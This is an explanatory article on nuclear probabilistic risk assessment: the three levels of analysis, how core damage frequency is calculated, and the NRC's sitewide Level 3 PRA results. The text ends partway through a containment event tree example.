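# The three levels of nuclear probabilistic risk assessment, and risk metrics such as core damage frequency

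## What does a reactor risk assessment ask at each of its three levels?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex installation will have a serious accident and how much harm will follow. Analysts model the ways an accident can unfold, estimate the frequency of each, and work out its consequences. Many countries call the method probabilistic safety assessment. For nuclear power plants, it has three levels. At Level 1 analysts estimate how often accidents damage the reactor core, at Level 2 how often radioactive material then escapes and how much of it, and at Level 3 how the escaped material affects people and land. Regulators base their numerical limits mostly on results from the first two levels and seldom on calculated deaths.

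### The physical problem

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are radioactive and build up in the fuel while the reactor runs. Some are gases, such as krypton and xenon, and others are solids, such as cesium and strontium. Many decay within minutes or hours, but a few take years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first major PRA of nuclear plants, concluded that only melting of the fuel in the core could release large amounts of fission products. It judged releases from used fuel stored on the site to be unlikely and small by comparison.

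Operators can stop the splitting of atoms within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. By the usual textbook figures, this decay heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown and still about half a percent a day later. A reactor that generates 1,200 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,600 megawatts of heat, so after a day water still has to carry away some 18 megawatts. If the water stops flowing and boils off, the fuel heats up until it melts, at around 5,000 °F (about 2,800 °C).

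Three barriers separate the fission products from the public. The first is the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the uranium, each about half an inch across and twelve feet long. The second is the coolant boundary, made up of the water-filled steel vessel that contains the tubes and the vessel's pipes and pumps. The third is the containment building, which surrounds the other two and is close to leaktight. While the building is intact, radioactive material settles on its inner surfaces and water sprays wash more of it out of the air, so a containment that fails late releases less than one that fails at once.

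The barriers are not independent. A loss of electric power that stops the cooling pumps can also stop the containment sprays, and a pipe break outside the containment building can let coolant and fission products bypass the containment. Knowing only that the core has melted is therefore not enough to predict how well the containment will work.

### Frequencies, conditional probabilities and the three levels

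The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page describes PRA using three questions, which practitioners call the risk triplet: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Modern assessments add a fourth question about how confident the analysts are in their answers.

A PRA expresses likelihood as either a frequency or a conditional probability. A frequency is the expected number of events per unit of time, usually per reactor-year, which is one reactor existing for one year. If an accident has a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one such accident about every 1,000 years on average. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened, such as the chance that containment fails once the core has melted. Multiplying a frequency by a conditional probability gives another frequency, and a PRA consists largely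 of such multiplications.

Level 1 begins with initiating events, disturbances such as a burst pipe or a loss of offsite power that force the plant's safety systems to respond. For each one, analysts ask which combinations of equipment failure and human error would leave the core without enough cooling. They need the plant's design and procedures, records of how often its pumps, valves and generators fail, and estimates of how often operators make mistakes. They produce a list of accident sequences and their frequencies. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core.

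Level 2 covers how the damaged core affects the containment and what radioactive material escapes. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* page gives two examples of what analysts must determine: whether steam generator tubes rupture, and whether the core debris comes to rest in a form that water can cool. The inputs are the condition of the plant when the core fails, the strength of the containment, and the physics of molten fuel, steam and hydrogen. The output is a set of possible releases, each with a frequency and a source term, meaning the amount, composition, timing, height and heat of the release. Analysts have less evidence here than at Level 1. Pumps fail often enough to leave a record, but for many of the physical processes in a melting core, the NRC's most recent large study had to rely on separate structural and combustion calculations or on engineering judgment (NRC,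 2022).

Level 3 estimates the effects of a release outside the site. Analysts combine the source term with weather records, population maps, land-use data, and assumptions about evacuation and sheltering. They calculate early deaths and injuries, later cancers, contaminated land and economic cost. The same release can drift over empty fields or fall with rain on a town, so they repeat the calculation for many possible weather conditions and report an average and a spread.

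### How results pass from one level to the next

A Level 1 model can produce many thousands of accident sequences, far too many to simulate how the core melts in each one. Analysts therefore group them into plant damage states. The sequences in each state expose the containment to much the same conditions, such as high pressure in the reactor and no working sprays. At the end of Level 2, analysts group accident progressions with similar source terms into release categories, so Level 3 needs one set of calculations per category.

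With those links in place, the whole assessment comes down to one sum:

Risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × P(j | i) × Cⱼ

Here fᵢ is the frequency of core damage sequence i, from Level 1. P(j | i) is the conditional probability that sequence i ends in release category j, from Level 2. Cⱼ is the average consequence of a release in category j, from Level 3. If C counts deaths, the result is in expected deaths per reactor-year. Cancers, land contamination and economic losses are each calculated in a separate sum. The sum of the fᵢ is the CDF.

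An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose a plant has two damage states. State A, in which the containment sprays still work, has a frequency of 8 per million reactor-years. State B, in which all power is gone, has a frequency of 2 per million. In state A, containment has a 95 percent chance of holding, a 4 percent chance of failing late and a 1 percent chance of failing early. In state B, the chances are 40, 55 and 5 percent. The table gives frequencies per million reactor-years.

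| Release category | From state A | From state B | Total | Deaths per release | Deaths per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment holds | 7.60 | 0.80 | 8.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment fails late | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 100 | 142 |
| Containment fails early | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1,000 | 180 |
| All | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | | 322 |

Early failures occur in under 2 percent of the core damage accidents but account for more than half of the deaths. Halving the frequency of state A cuts the CDF by 40 percent but the deaths by only 17 percent. Halving the frequency of state B cuts the CDF by 10 percent and the deaths by about a third. How closely a real plant resembles this invented one is an empirical question, but the example shows that core damage frequency and harm need not change in proportion.

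The formula treats the consequence as depending only on the release category, but an earthquake that wrecks a plant may also wreck the roads out of the district. According to the NRC, its staff therefore calculated release frequencies separately for fires, earthquakes and high winds, and changed the evacuation model for earthquakes and high winds. They used plant damage states to choose what to simulate and to keep the flow of information manageable, but still carried every Level 1 sequence through the Level 2 model, which avoided part of the loss of detail that comes with sorting.

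The three levels do not fit every source of radioactivity neatly. For spent fuel pools, the NRC's analysts could define a fuel damage frequency that serves the same purpose as CDF. For the dry casks that hold older fuel, they built a single model covering Levels 1 and 2 together and defined no counterpart to CDF. An intermediate measure is useful for reactors because core damage is a distinct event that precedes nearly every large release.

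### Where the division came from

The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) covered the full chain from equipment failure to public harm before anyone had numbered the stages. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team borrowed many of its methods from the US Department of Defense and NASA.

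Rasmussen's team had to estimate the risk because they could not measure it. Commercial reactors of the kind they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a fuel melting accident, but a true frequency as high as 1 or 1.5 in 100 per reactor-year was still statistically plausible. The team broke accidents down into failures of parts for which records did exist, and estimated about 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. They then estimated the consequences, and put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion.

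The second number drew especially heavy criticism. The NRC study's charts comparing reactors with other dangers counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But Lewis's group had also strongly recommended that the NRC use PRA to re-examine its own rules, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 two official inquiries encouraged its use as well. The foreword to the NRC's *PRA Procedures Guide*, a January 1983 manual that the American Nuclear Society and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers prepared with NRC funding, gives this history.

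That manual's chapter on organizing a PRA gives separate schedules and manpower for Level 1, Level 2 and Level 3 PRAs. The numbered levels seem to have started as a way to specify how much work a client was ordering. The review draft of the *PRA procedures guide* had four levels of scope: plant systems; systems and containment; systems, containment and consequences; and a full assessment that added external events such as earthquakes. Today the range of hazards is chosen separately from the level, so a Level 1 PRA may include earthquakes and a Level 3 PRA may leave them out.

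### The NRC's Level 3 PRA project

The running example from here on is the NRC's Level 3 PRA project. The NRC had last sponsored Level 3 PRAs in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants published in 1990. It covered one reactor at a time, mostly at full power, and excluded stored fuel. In September 2011 the Commission told its staff to assess a whole site. Work on the project began in 2012, according to the American Nuclear Society news item *NRC seeks public comment on PRA project*.

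*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes a site with two nearly identical pressurized water reactors. Each is a Westinghouse design with four coolant loops and a large dry containment, and produces about 1,200 megawatts of electricity. The surrounding area is sparsely populated, especially within five miles. The owner volunteered the data, and the NRC refers to the site only as the reference plant. The study also covers the spent fuel pools and dry casks. It considers hazards including internal faults, floods and fires, as well as earthquakes, tornadoes, aircraft and meteorites, but the analysts modeled in detail only those they could not screen out as negligible.

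The NRC describes the scope as all hazards and all modes of operation, which somewhat overstates what the totals cover. For a reactor at low power or shut down, the staff modeled only internal events because resources ran short, so the totals leave out fires, floods and earthquakes during an outage. The staff deliberately excluded sabotage and terrorism, and they left out failures of digital controls and software. They also assumed constant failure rates, so the results don't reflect equipment failing more often as it ages. For fires, they relied on the owner's PRA, which outside experts reviewed, and did no independent analysis.

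The main model represents the plant as it was in August 2012. The owner has since made two important changes. The pumps that circulate the reactor coolant now have shutdown seals, which limit how much water leaks along the pump shafts when seal cooling fails. The plant also has diverse and flexible coping strategies, which the industry calls FLEX. These combine installed equipment that can survive natural hazards with portable backup equipment kept on site, and crews can bring in more from elsewhere. The NRC ordered plants to prepare such strategies in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

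The staff ran a second set of calculations to account for the changes. Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, label the two sets "Circa-2012" and "2020-FLEX", and figures from the project are hard to interpret without one of those labels. In *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, Anderson (2026) credits FLEX with roughly halving core damage frequency.

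Publication has been slow. The NRC's *Master List of L3PRA Project Public Reports (Drafts for Comment)* lists 21 draft volumes, dated from April 2022 to September 2025. The NRC released a draft summary of the whole project on May 20, 2026. Its notice announcing the summary, *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), describes the summary as completing the project and sets a July 20 deadline for comments. Anderson responded by asking that the final report rule out any new expectation that existing plants carry out full Level 3 PRAs. Her members have an obvious financial interest in that position. As of early December 2026, the NRC does not appear to have issued a final version.

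The NRC also warns against using the results to judge the real plant's risk. The data are from 2012, and the staff altered them to fit the agency's own modeling conventions. In 2022 the NRC said it was inappropriate to use the reports to assess the reference plant's risk, and ruled them out as a basis for any regulatory decision about it. By September 2025 the wording was weaker, with Wood and colleagues writing only that the reports will not be the "sole basis" for such a decision.

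## How is core damage frequency calculated?

Analysts still estimate core damage frequency as Rasmussen's team did, by calculating it from records of smaller events, such as a pump failing to start. In *Some Frequently Asked Questions*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) discuss whether PRA is still needed now that accidents, including Fukushima Daiichi, have supplied data. The accident record gives a rough average for a very mixed set of reactors, but an owner cannot learn from it which pump or procedure matters most at a particular plant.

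### Finding the initiating events

Analysts compile the list of initiating events from operating records, earlier PRAs and a search through the plant's systems, and group the events that require the same response. For the reference plant at power, the NRC staff modeled 36. Some are routine, such as a turbine trip. Others are pipe breaks of various sizes, a ruptured steam generator tube, or the loss of an electrical panel that safety equipment depends on. Loss of offsite power appears four times because the time needed to restore power depends on whether the plant, the switchyard, the grid or the weather caused the loss.

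Each initiating event needs a frequency. For the commoner ones, the staff counted occurrences at pressurized water reactors, mostly between 1995 and 2010, and where possible left out early data that might reflect a learning period. A raw count works badly for rare events, since something that has not happened in 1,000 reactor-years would get a frequency of zero. Bayesian updating avoids this. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses earlier knowledge about the rate, and revises it in light of the count. With the usual gamma-shaped prior, the revised average is

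rate = (a + n) / (b + T)

where n is the number of events in T years, and the prior counts as a further a events in b years. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that carries very little information, has a = 0.5 and b = 0. Zero events in 1,000 years then gives 0.5/1,000, or 5 in 10,000 per year.

The staff used a variant called empirical Bayes where the data allowed it. They used data from all plants to estimate how the rate varies between them, took that distribution as the prior, and updated it with each plant's own record. They pooled the plants and used the Jeffreys prior when there were too few events or the plants' rates looked similar.

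Neither method helps much with large pipe breaks, so the staff used published values based partly on expert judgment. Data on loss of offsite power are also sparse, and the staff made no plant-specific estimate. This is a weakness because grid failures were the largest single contributor to core damage. As a check, the staff calculated separate rates for the northeastern and southeastern grids.

A more basic doubt is whether the list of initiating events is complete. If nobody thinks of an event, its frequency is missing from the sum, and the calculated total is too low unless cautious assumptions elsewhere make up for it. Analysts compare their lists with those of other PRAs and invite outside review. On the Level 3 project, the reviewers included the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and a group of reactor owners. These checks are more likely to catch one team's oversight than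 a gap common to the whole profession. Real incidents are a more independent check. Siu, Gifford and colleagues, in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, reviewed ten incidents involving floods and other storm hazards for lessons about PRA methods.

### Success criteria and event trees

Analysts next set success criteria for each initiating event. A success criterion is a minimum set of equipment and actions that would prevent core damage, usually with a deadline, such as one of two pumps running within half an hour. Engineers determine these criteria by simulating temperatures, pressures and water levels with different equipment unavailable, and checking whether the core stays below a damage threshold, which varies between studies. The NRC staff took most of their criteria from the owner's PRA and confirmed selected ones with MELCOR, a computer code that simulates severe accidents.

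In the model, if the reactor coolant pumps lose seal cooling, operators have 13 minutes to switch them off before the seals leak badly. The criteria normally cover the first 24 hours after the accident starts. When a sequence reached that point with the core intact but plant conditions still worsening, the staff generally followed it for 72 hours.

An event tree sets out the possible paths from one initiating event, splitting wherever a safety function may succeed or fail. For example, after a loss of offsite power, the emergency diesel generators should start. If they all fail, the plant is in station blackout, with no alternating current. A steam-driven pump can still send water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, but its controls depend on batteries. Later branches cover whether that pump works, whether the coolant pump seals hold and whether power is recovered.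 Every path that ends in core damage is an accident sequence.

The probability at each branch must account for what has already happened on the path. A motor-driven pump that normally works 99 times in 100 will not run in a blackout. Analysts handle such dependencies in the fault trees, which supply the failure probabilities for the branches.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

To draw a fault tree, an analyst starts with the failure of a system and works backward through everything that could cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur to cause the failure above them, and an OR gate joins faults that can each cause it alone. The tree stops at basic events, such as "diesel A fails to start" or "diesel A is out for maintenance", for which analysts have data or can make an estimate.

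Suppose two diesels both need water from one cooling system. Let A and B stand for failures of the diesels themselves and W for failure of the cooling water. Writing AND as multiplication and OR as addition, the condition for losing both diesels is

(A + W)(B + W) = AB + W

The other terms drop out because any combination that includes W is already covered by W alone. The remaining terms are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient for the outcome. Here they are A and B together, and W by itself, because one fault in the cooling water disables both of the plant's diesels.

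Software performs the same reduction on a full plant model, combining the fault trees along each accident sequence. Analysts also use fault trees to calculate the frequency of some initiating events. The NRC staff did this for the loss of nuclear service cooling water, which can disable the diesels and lead to leaking pump seals.

The staff used industry averages as the prior for equipment failure rates. For devices whose performance the reference plant's owner reports to a shared industry database, they updated those averages with the plant's own record. An NRC appendix lists the resulting probabilities with their uncertainty distributions.

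### A station blackout, and the effect of common causes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year. Each of its two diesels has a 0.03 probability of failing when needed, and the probability that nobody restores power in time is 0.1. The steam-driven pump is left out for simplicity. If the diesels fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

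0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year

or about once in 370,000 years.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two diesels of the same make probably share a design, a fuel supplier and a maintenance crew, and one bad fuel delivery or wrongly set relay could stop both. This is common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. With a beta factor of 0.05, the probability of losing both diesels is

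(0.95 × 0.03)² + 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0008 + 0.0015 = 0.0023

and the sequence frequency rises to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Shared causes account for only one in twenty failures of each diesel but make the sequence about two and a half times as frequent.

Common-cause failures also limit the benefit of extra equipment. If the diesels failed independently, adding a third would cut the frequency by a factor of 33, to 8 × 10⁻⁸. With the beta factor, the frequency falls only to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, because the shared cause disables all three.

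That last result is probably too gloomy, since a shared cause need not disable every member of a group. The alpha-factor model allows for partial failures. In it, α₁ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly one component fails, α₂ the fraction in which exactly two fail, and so on. For a pair of components the two models are linked by

β = 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂)

With a beta factor of 0.05, both diesels fail in about 2.6 percent of failure events. The two figures differ because a double failure counts as one event but two diesel failures.

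Two safety components seldom fail together at any one plant, so analysts use data from the whole industry. They then have to assume that common-cause failures at other plants are a fair guide to those at the plant being studied. This assumption can strongly affect the calculated core damage frequency. In the Circa-2012 model, the two most important basic events were common-cause failures, and according to the NRC they contributed nearly a third of the core damage frequency from internal events. One involved the circuit breakers that disconnect the plant from an offsite line that has lost power, and the other involved the devices that connect equipment to the diesel generators in steps.

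A flat 0.1 also oversimplifies power recovery. The chance of still being without power falls with time, and a diesel that runs for six hours before failing gives the grid crew six more hours to restore it. Analysts average over the possible failure times, a step called convolution. The NRC staff gave no credit for recovery after the batteries in the turbine building ran out, which they estimated would take two hours. They also gave none when restoring power would not help, such as when the breakers had jammed, which helps explain why the breaker and loading failures ranked so high.

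### Human error

Cut sets include mistakes by operators as well as equipment failures. To estimate the probability of a mistake, analysts consider how the crew might misread the situation or respond too late, and how they might carry out the steps incorrectly. For urgent actions, the NRC staff used a method that compares the time available with the time crews need. For other actions, they used decision trees of possible causes of error. They also reworked estimates from the owner's PRA where the chance of a misjudgment was 1 in 10,000 or less, because they considered those estimates too low.

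In the updated model, the 2020-FLEX case, one operator error contributes to more than 25 percent of the core damage frequency from internal events and floods. The error is failing to restart the plant's systems when power returns after a blackout. The NRC model gives it a probability of 5.7 percent, mostly because the task has so many steps. The staff took the 5.7 percent directly from the owner's PRA. If the true value were twice as high, the core damage frequency from internal events and floods would rise by at least a quarter.

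Errors can also depend on one another. If two mistakes each have a probability of 1 in 100, multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000, but a crew that has misunderstood the plant may well make both. Analysts therefore raise the probability of the later error by an amount that depends on factors such as stress and timing. The staff repeated the whole dependency analysis after changing the event trees, and also tested the effect of setting a minimum probability for combined errors. Few real accidents are available to check these numbers against, so human error remains one of the less certain parts of a Level 1 model.

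### Adding up the cut sets and ranking their parts

The frequency of a cut set is the initiating event frequency multiplied by the probabilities of the other failures in it. Analysts usually add these frequencies to get the core damage frequency, a shortcut called the rare-event approximation. The sum double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur at once, but this overlap is negligible when every probability is small.

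Adding the probabilities of cut sets overestimates the total when failures are likely. Two independent cut sets with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, although the chance that at least one occurs is 0.8. Strong earthquakes make many failures likely. For earthquakes, Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues (2023) give a total release frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year in the project's *Volume 4*, but a core damage frequency of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, although core damage comes before every one of those releases. They attribute the excess to high failure probabilities and to cut sets that are no longer minimal once they have passed into the Level 2 model.

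A large model has too many cut sets to list, so the software discards those with frequencies below a cutoff. The NRC set this cutoff at 10⁻¹² per reactor-critical-year for its 2022 overview, ten times lower than in its earlier runs. Analysts can check whether a cutoff is low enough by lowering it until the total core damage frequency stops changing noticeably.

Two measures help show which basic events matter. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from cut sets containing the event. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if the event were certain to happen. For the illustrative blackout with a beta factor of 0.05, the values are as follows.

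| Basic event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel A fails on its own | 0.0285 | 0.35 | 13 |
| Both diesels fail from a shared cause | 0.0015 | 0.65 | about 430 |
| Nobody restores power in time | 0.1 | 1.00 | 10 |

An engineer looking for improvements would start with events of high Fussell-Vesely importance, since making them less likely reduces core damage frequency the most. A high risk achievement worth indicates something that is reliable now and must remain reliable. Fussell-Vesely values usually add up to more than 1 because each cut set counts toward every event in it. All these figures would be lower in a whole-plant model, since one sequence is only part of the total.

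### The reference plant's results for internal events

For internal events and floods at power, the NRC calculated a core damage frequency of 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-critical-year in the Circa-2012 case, or about once in 15,000 years of operation. Loss of offsite power accounted for 61 percent of this frequency, and floods for about 1 percent. With the new pump seals and FLEX, the total fell to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives rounded frequencies per million reactor-critical-years.

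| Initiating event | Circa-2012 | 2020-FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power: grid | 18.3 | 5.6 |
| Loss of offsite power: switchyard | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Loss of offsite power: weather | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Loss of offsite power: plant | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Loss of nuclear service cooling water | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Medium-sized pipe break | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Everything else | 14.1 | 10.4 |
| Total | 64.7 | 26.7 |

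The new seals explain most of the drop in core damage frequency from loss of cooling water, because such a loss usually led to core damage through leaking seals. The frequency from pipe breaks did not change. The staff credited FLEX only where operators declare an extended loss of alternating current, and they did not count the portable equipment as a substitute for the pumps that a pipe break requires. They also did not credit FLEX when offsite power returns but operators fail to restart the systems, so that error dominates the updated results.

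Some of the remaining core damage frequency is there because the staff added credit for FLEX by hand and stopped before reaching the leading cut sets for the loss of a main electrical bus. They found that FLEX could have dealt with those cut sets, but judged that adding the credit would not change the study's findings much.

### Why a narrow range can mislead

The probability of each basic event is uncertain, so analysts use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the resulting uncertainty in core damage frequency. A computer draws a value for each event from its distribution, recalculates the core damage frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. For the 2020-FLEX case, the 95th percentile of the results was 8.4 times the 5th percentile. The NRC staff called this a tight distribution and suspected that the many well-understood events were masking a few poorly understood ones. When they ran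 the sampling again using only the cut sets for weather-related loss of offsite power, the ratio rose to 16.

Averaging explains part of this, since a high draw for one event tends to offset a low draw for another. The sampling also doesn't vary the model's structure. Every draw uses the same event trees, success criteria and two-hour battery limit, so an error in one of these affects every draw without widening the range.

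The staff therefore varied some of their assumptions. They had modeled FLEX as one basic event with a failure probability of 0.3, and had assigned the same probability to failing to keep the steam-driven pump running without electric power. Both values came from expert judgment. Together they give a 0.09 chance that neither measure works. The table shows how the core damage frequency, per million reactor-critical-years, changed when the staff varied these values.

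| Case | FLEX fails | Steam-driven pump fails | Both fail | Core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circa-2012, old seals | – | – | – | 64.7 |
| New seals only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 56.8 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 32.0 |
| 2020-FLEX | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 26.7 |
| Optimistic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 24.7 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

In the cases with new seals, the core damage frequency rises almost exactly linearly with p, the chance that both measures fail, and is about 24 + 33p per million. Even if FLEX never failed, the frequency would still be about 24 per million. If the failures were completely dependent, so that the steam-driven pump always failed whenever FLEX did, p would be 0.3 instead of 0.09, and the frequency would be about 34 per million.

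The staff concluded from these cases that their values were reasonable and that a more detailed assessment of FLEX would be of very little use to the project. The table supports the second conclusion, at least for the total, but it provides no evidence that crews would fail 30 percent of the time rather than 10 or 60 percent. That evidence has to come from work like a separate NRC study, in which analysts visited plants and estimated human error for specific FLEX actions. Wood and colleagues also accept that regulatory uses, such as assessing a particular incident, may need better numbers.

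### Fire, earthquake and wind

Internal events account for less than half of the core damage risk at power. Sancaktar and colleagues give the following frequencies per million reactor-critical-years. The last column shows the assumed chance that FLEX and the steam-driven pump both fail.

| Hazard | Circa-2012 | 2020-FLEX | Reduction | Both measures fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 64.7 | 26.7 | 59% | 0.09 |
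| Fires inside the plant | 61.4 | 53.4 | 13% | 0.50 |
| Earthquakes | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21% | 0.50 |
| High winds | 13.8 | 4.9 | 65% | 0.25 |
| All hazards at power | 151 | 93 | 38% | |

The 38 percent fall is smaller than the halving that Anderson, speaking for the industry, credits to FLEX. Her figure fits internal events and winds but not fires, which now account for 57 percent of the total. The staff deliberately chose a pessimistic value for fires because a fire may damage the equipment that FLEX relies on, and the model did not track that damage. Even perfect FLEX would cut the fire total by only 18 percent, so this choice has a limited effect.

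A fire can disable several systems at once and leave the operators with few options, so human error matters more than random equipment failure. The largest contributor in the Circa-2012 case, at 24 percent, is failure to start "bleed and feed" cooling, a last resort when the steam generators cannot remove heat. Operators pump water into the reactor and let it escape through relief valves. Failure to switch off the coolant pumps after a loss of seal cooling adds 11 percent.

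For earthquakes, analysts divide ground motion into bands and multiply the frequency of each band by the probability that shaking of that strength leads to core damage. Most of the risk comes from the middle of the range. In the Circa-2012 case, shaking between 0.5 and 1.5 times the acceleration of gravity contributed 74 percent of the core damage frequency from earthquakes. The most violent earthquakes would almost certainly damage the core, but they are so rare that they contributed only about 2 percent. Shaking is also a common cause of failure because it affects similar equipment at the same moment, so the staff modeled some of those failures as occurring together.

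The FLEX estimate for earthquakes is crude because Sancaktar and colleagues used one failure probability for every strength of shaking. They acknowledge that this overstates FLEX's effectiveness in strong earthquakes and understates it in weak ones. For winds, nearly every modeled event cuts off offsite power, so FLEX can reduce more of the risk. About three quarters of the wind total comes from straight-line winds, and most of that from speeds below 129 miles per hour.

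The Monte Carlo ranges seem inconsistent with these descriptions. The ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile was about 4 for fires, 11 for earthquakes and 14 for winds. Fires have the narrowest range of all, although the staff say that fires, earthquakes and winds may all have larger modeling uncertainties than internal events. The narrow range is therefore little reason to trust the fire result most.

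### Risk during shutdown

A shut-down reactor still produces decay heat, and some of its safety equipment is often out of service for maintenance. For internal events during shutdown, Wood and colleagues calculated a core damage frequency of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ with FLEX. Loss of offsite power contributed nearly 70 percent of the core damage frequency in the Circa-2012 case.

The next largest contributor is draining too much coolant. Before refueling, operators may lower the coolant to "midloop", about halfway down the large pipes that join the reactor vessel. If they drain too much, the cooling system can fail, and the little water left soon starts to boil. The staff put the chance of draining too far at 4.1 in 1,000 each time operators enter midloop. These errors before refueling make up 10 percent of the Circa-2012 shutdown total and 19 percent of the updated one. Their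 share is higher in the updated total because FLEX does almost nothing about them.

Two outage stages with the refueling cavity flooded together contributed about 45 percent of the Circa-2012 shutdown total, even though the extra water makes accidents develop more slowly. These stages contribute so much because they last a long time and much of the backup equipment is unavailable. Only one train of emergency power is in service, so its failure alone leaves the plant without emergency power. Several single component failures therefore rank above the common-cause failures that are so important at power. Operators also have to start most of the responses themselves, whereas many safety systems start automatically at power.

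The shutdown figures are per calendar year and already account for how long each stage lasts. Analysts have to multiply the at-power figures by the fraction of the year the reactor runs before adding them to the shutdown figures. If that fraction were 90 percent, the combined frequency would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year in the Circa-2012 case and 9 × 10⁻⁵ with FLEX. These sums are for one of the site's two reactors, and an event that damages both counts separately toward each reactor's frequency.

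## What happens after the core is damaged, and how often does containment fail?

In the Circa-2012 model of the reference plant, the containment stays intact in about a third of core damage accidents. In 64 percent it fails late, typically a day or more after the accident begins. About 1 percent lead to a large early release.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2010 safety guide SSG-4 describes the usual steps of a Level 2 analysis, and the NRC staff followed much the same steps. The agency has since drafted a revision of the guide, DS528.

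### Sorting the accidents and simulating a few

The NRC staff first added three questions to the end of every Level 1 sequence: whether the containment is sealed, whether its sprays work, and whether its fan coolers work. They then sorted the sequences by accident type, whether the steam generators were still removing heat, and the condition of the emergency cooling pumps and their water tank. This gives 384 possible plant damage states, but seven account for 95.5 percent of the frequency.

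In five of those seven, which make up 91 percent of the total frequency, neither the sprays nor the fan coolers work, usually because the loss of power or cooling water that damaged the core also disabled them. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the model cannot restore the sprays and coolers in accidents where offsite power returns but operators fail to restart the plant's systems.

The staff chose eight representative sequences from the main damage states and simulated them with MELCOR. They made 36 main runs, including variants and cases in which operators intervene. They chose the sequences in 2014 from an earlier version of the model. Medium-sized pipe breaks now account for a larger share of the damage state frequency, about 3.5 percent, but no run is dedicated to them. The staff considered the coverage more than sufficient, but in the updated results, the most frequent single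 sequence in any of the significant release categories starts with a medium-sized pipe break, and its source term comes from a simulated blackout.

One of the blackout runs shows the usual order of events. The plant loses all alternating current, and the steam-driven pump never delivers water. After 2.4 hours, the water level drops below the top of the fuel. At 3.9 hours, the hottest cladding reaches 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). At 4.5 hours, the hot leg, the large pipe that carries water from the reactor vessel to a steam generator, bursts from the heat. The molten core breaks through the bottom of the vessel at 7.7 hours, but the containment holds until 48 hours. If the steam-driven pump runs for the first four hours, the vessel fails at 21 hours and the containment at 68 hours.

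### The containment event tree

A containment event tree works like a Level 1 event tree, but many of its branches concern physical processes. The tree for the reference plant has 12 questions, roughly in time order, and 148 paths that lead to 16 release categories. In the table, "scrubbing" means that sprays or a pool of water removes radioactive particles before they escape.

| Period | What analysts ask |
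|---|---|
| Start of core damage | Are crews still feeding the steam generators after the batteries have run out? Is the containment already open or bypassed? |
| Until the vessel fails | Is the reactor at high, medium or low pressure? Can crews stop the melting inside the vessel? Does the containment fail, or do steam generator tubes rupture? Is there scrubbing? |
| As the vessel fails, and up to about 30 minutes after | Does an explosion, a fire or a spray of molten fuel break the containment? |
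| The following hours and days | Does the melt keep eroding the concrete floor? Is there scrubbing? Does the containment fail late? |
| Bypass accidents only | Do the steam generator relief valves stay open? Does the building next to the containment fail? |

A smaller tree with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. It starts from the earlier example damage state, a blackout with a frequency of 2 per million reactor-years. There is a 1 percent chance that the containment is open from the start. If it is sealed, there is a 3 percent chance that steam generator tubes rupture. If the tubes hold, there is a 1 percent chance that the containment fails along with the vessel. If it survives, there is a 15 percent chance that a hydrogen burn breaks it later. If that doesn't happen, crews have a 50 percent chance of restoring cooling before the pressure gets too high.

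| Path | Calculation | Share | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open from the start | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Tubes rupture | 0.99 × 0.03 | 3.0% | 0.06 |
| Fails with the vessel | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
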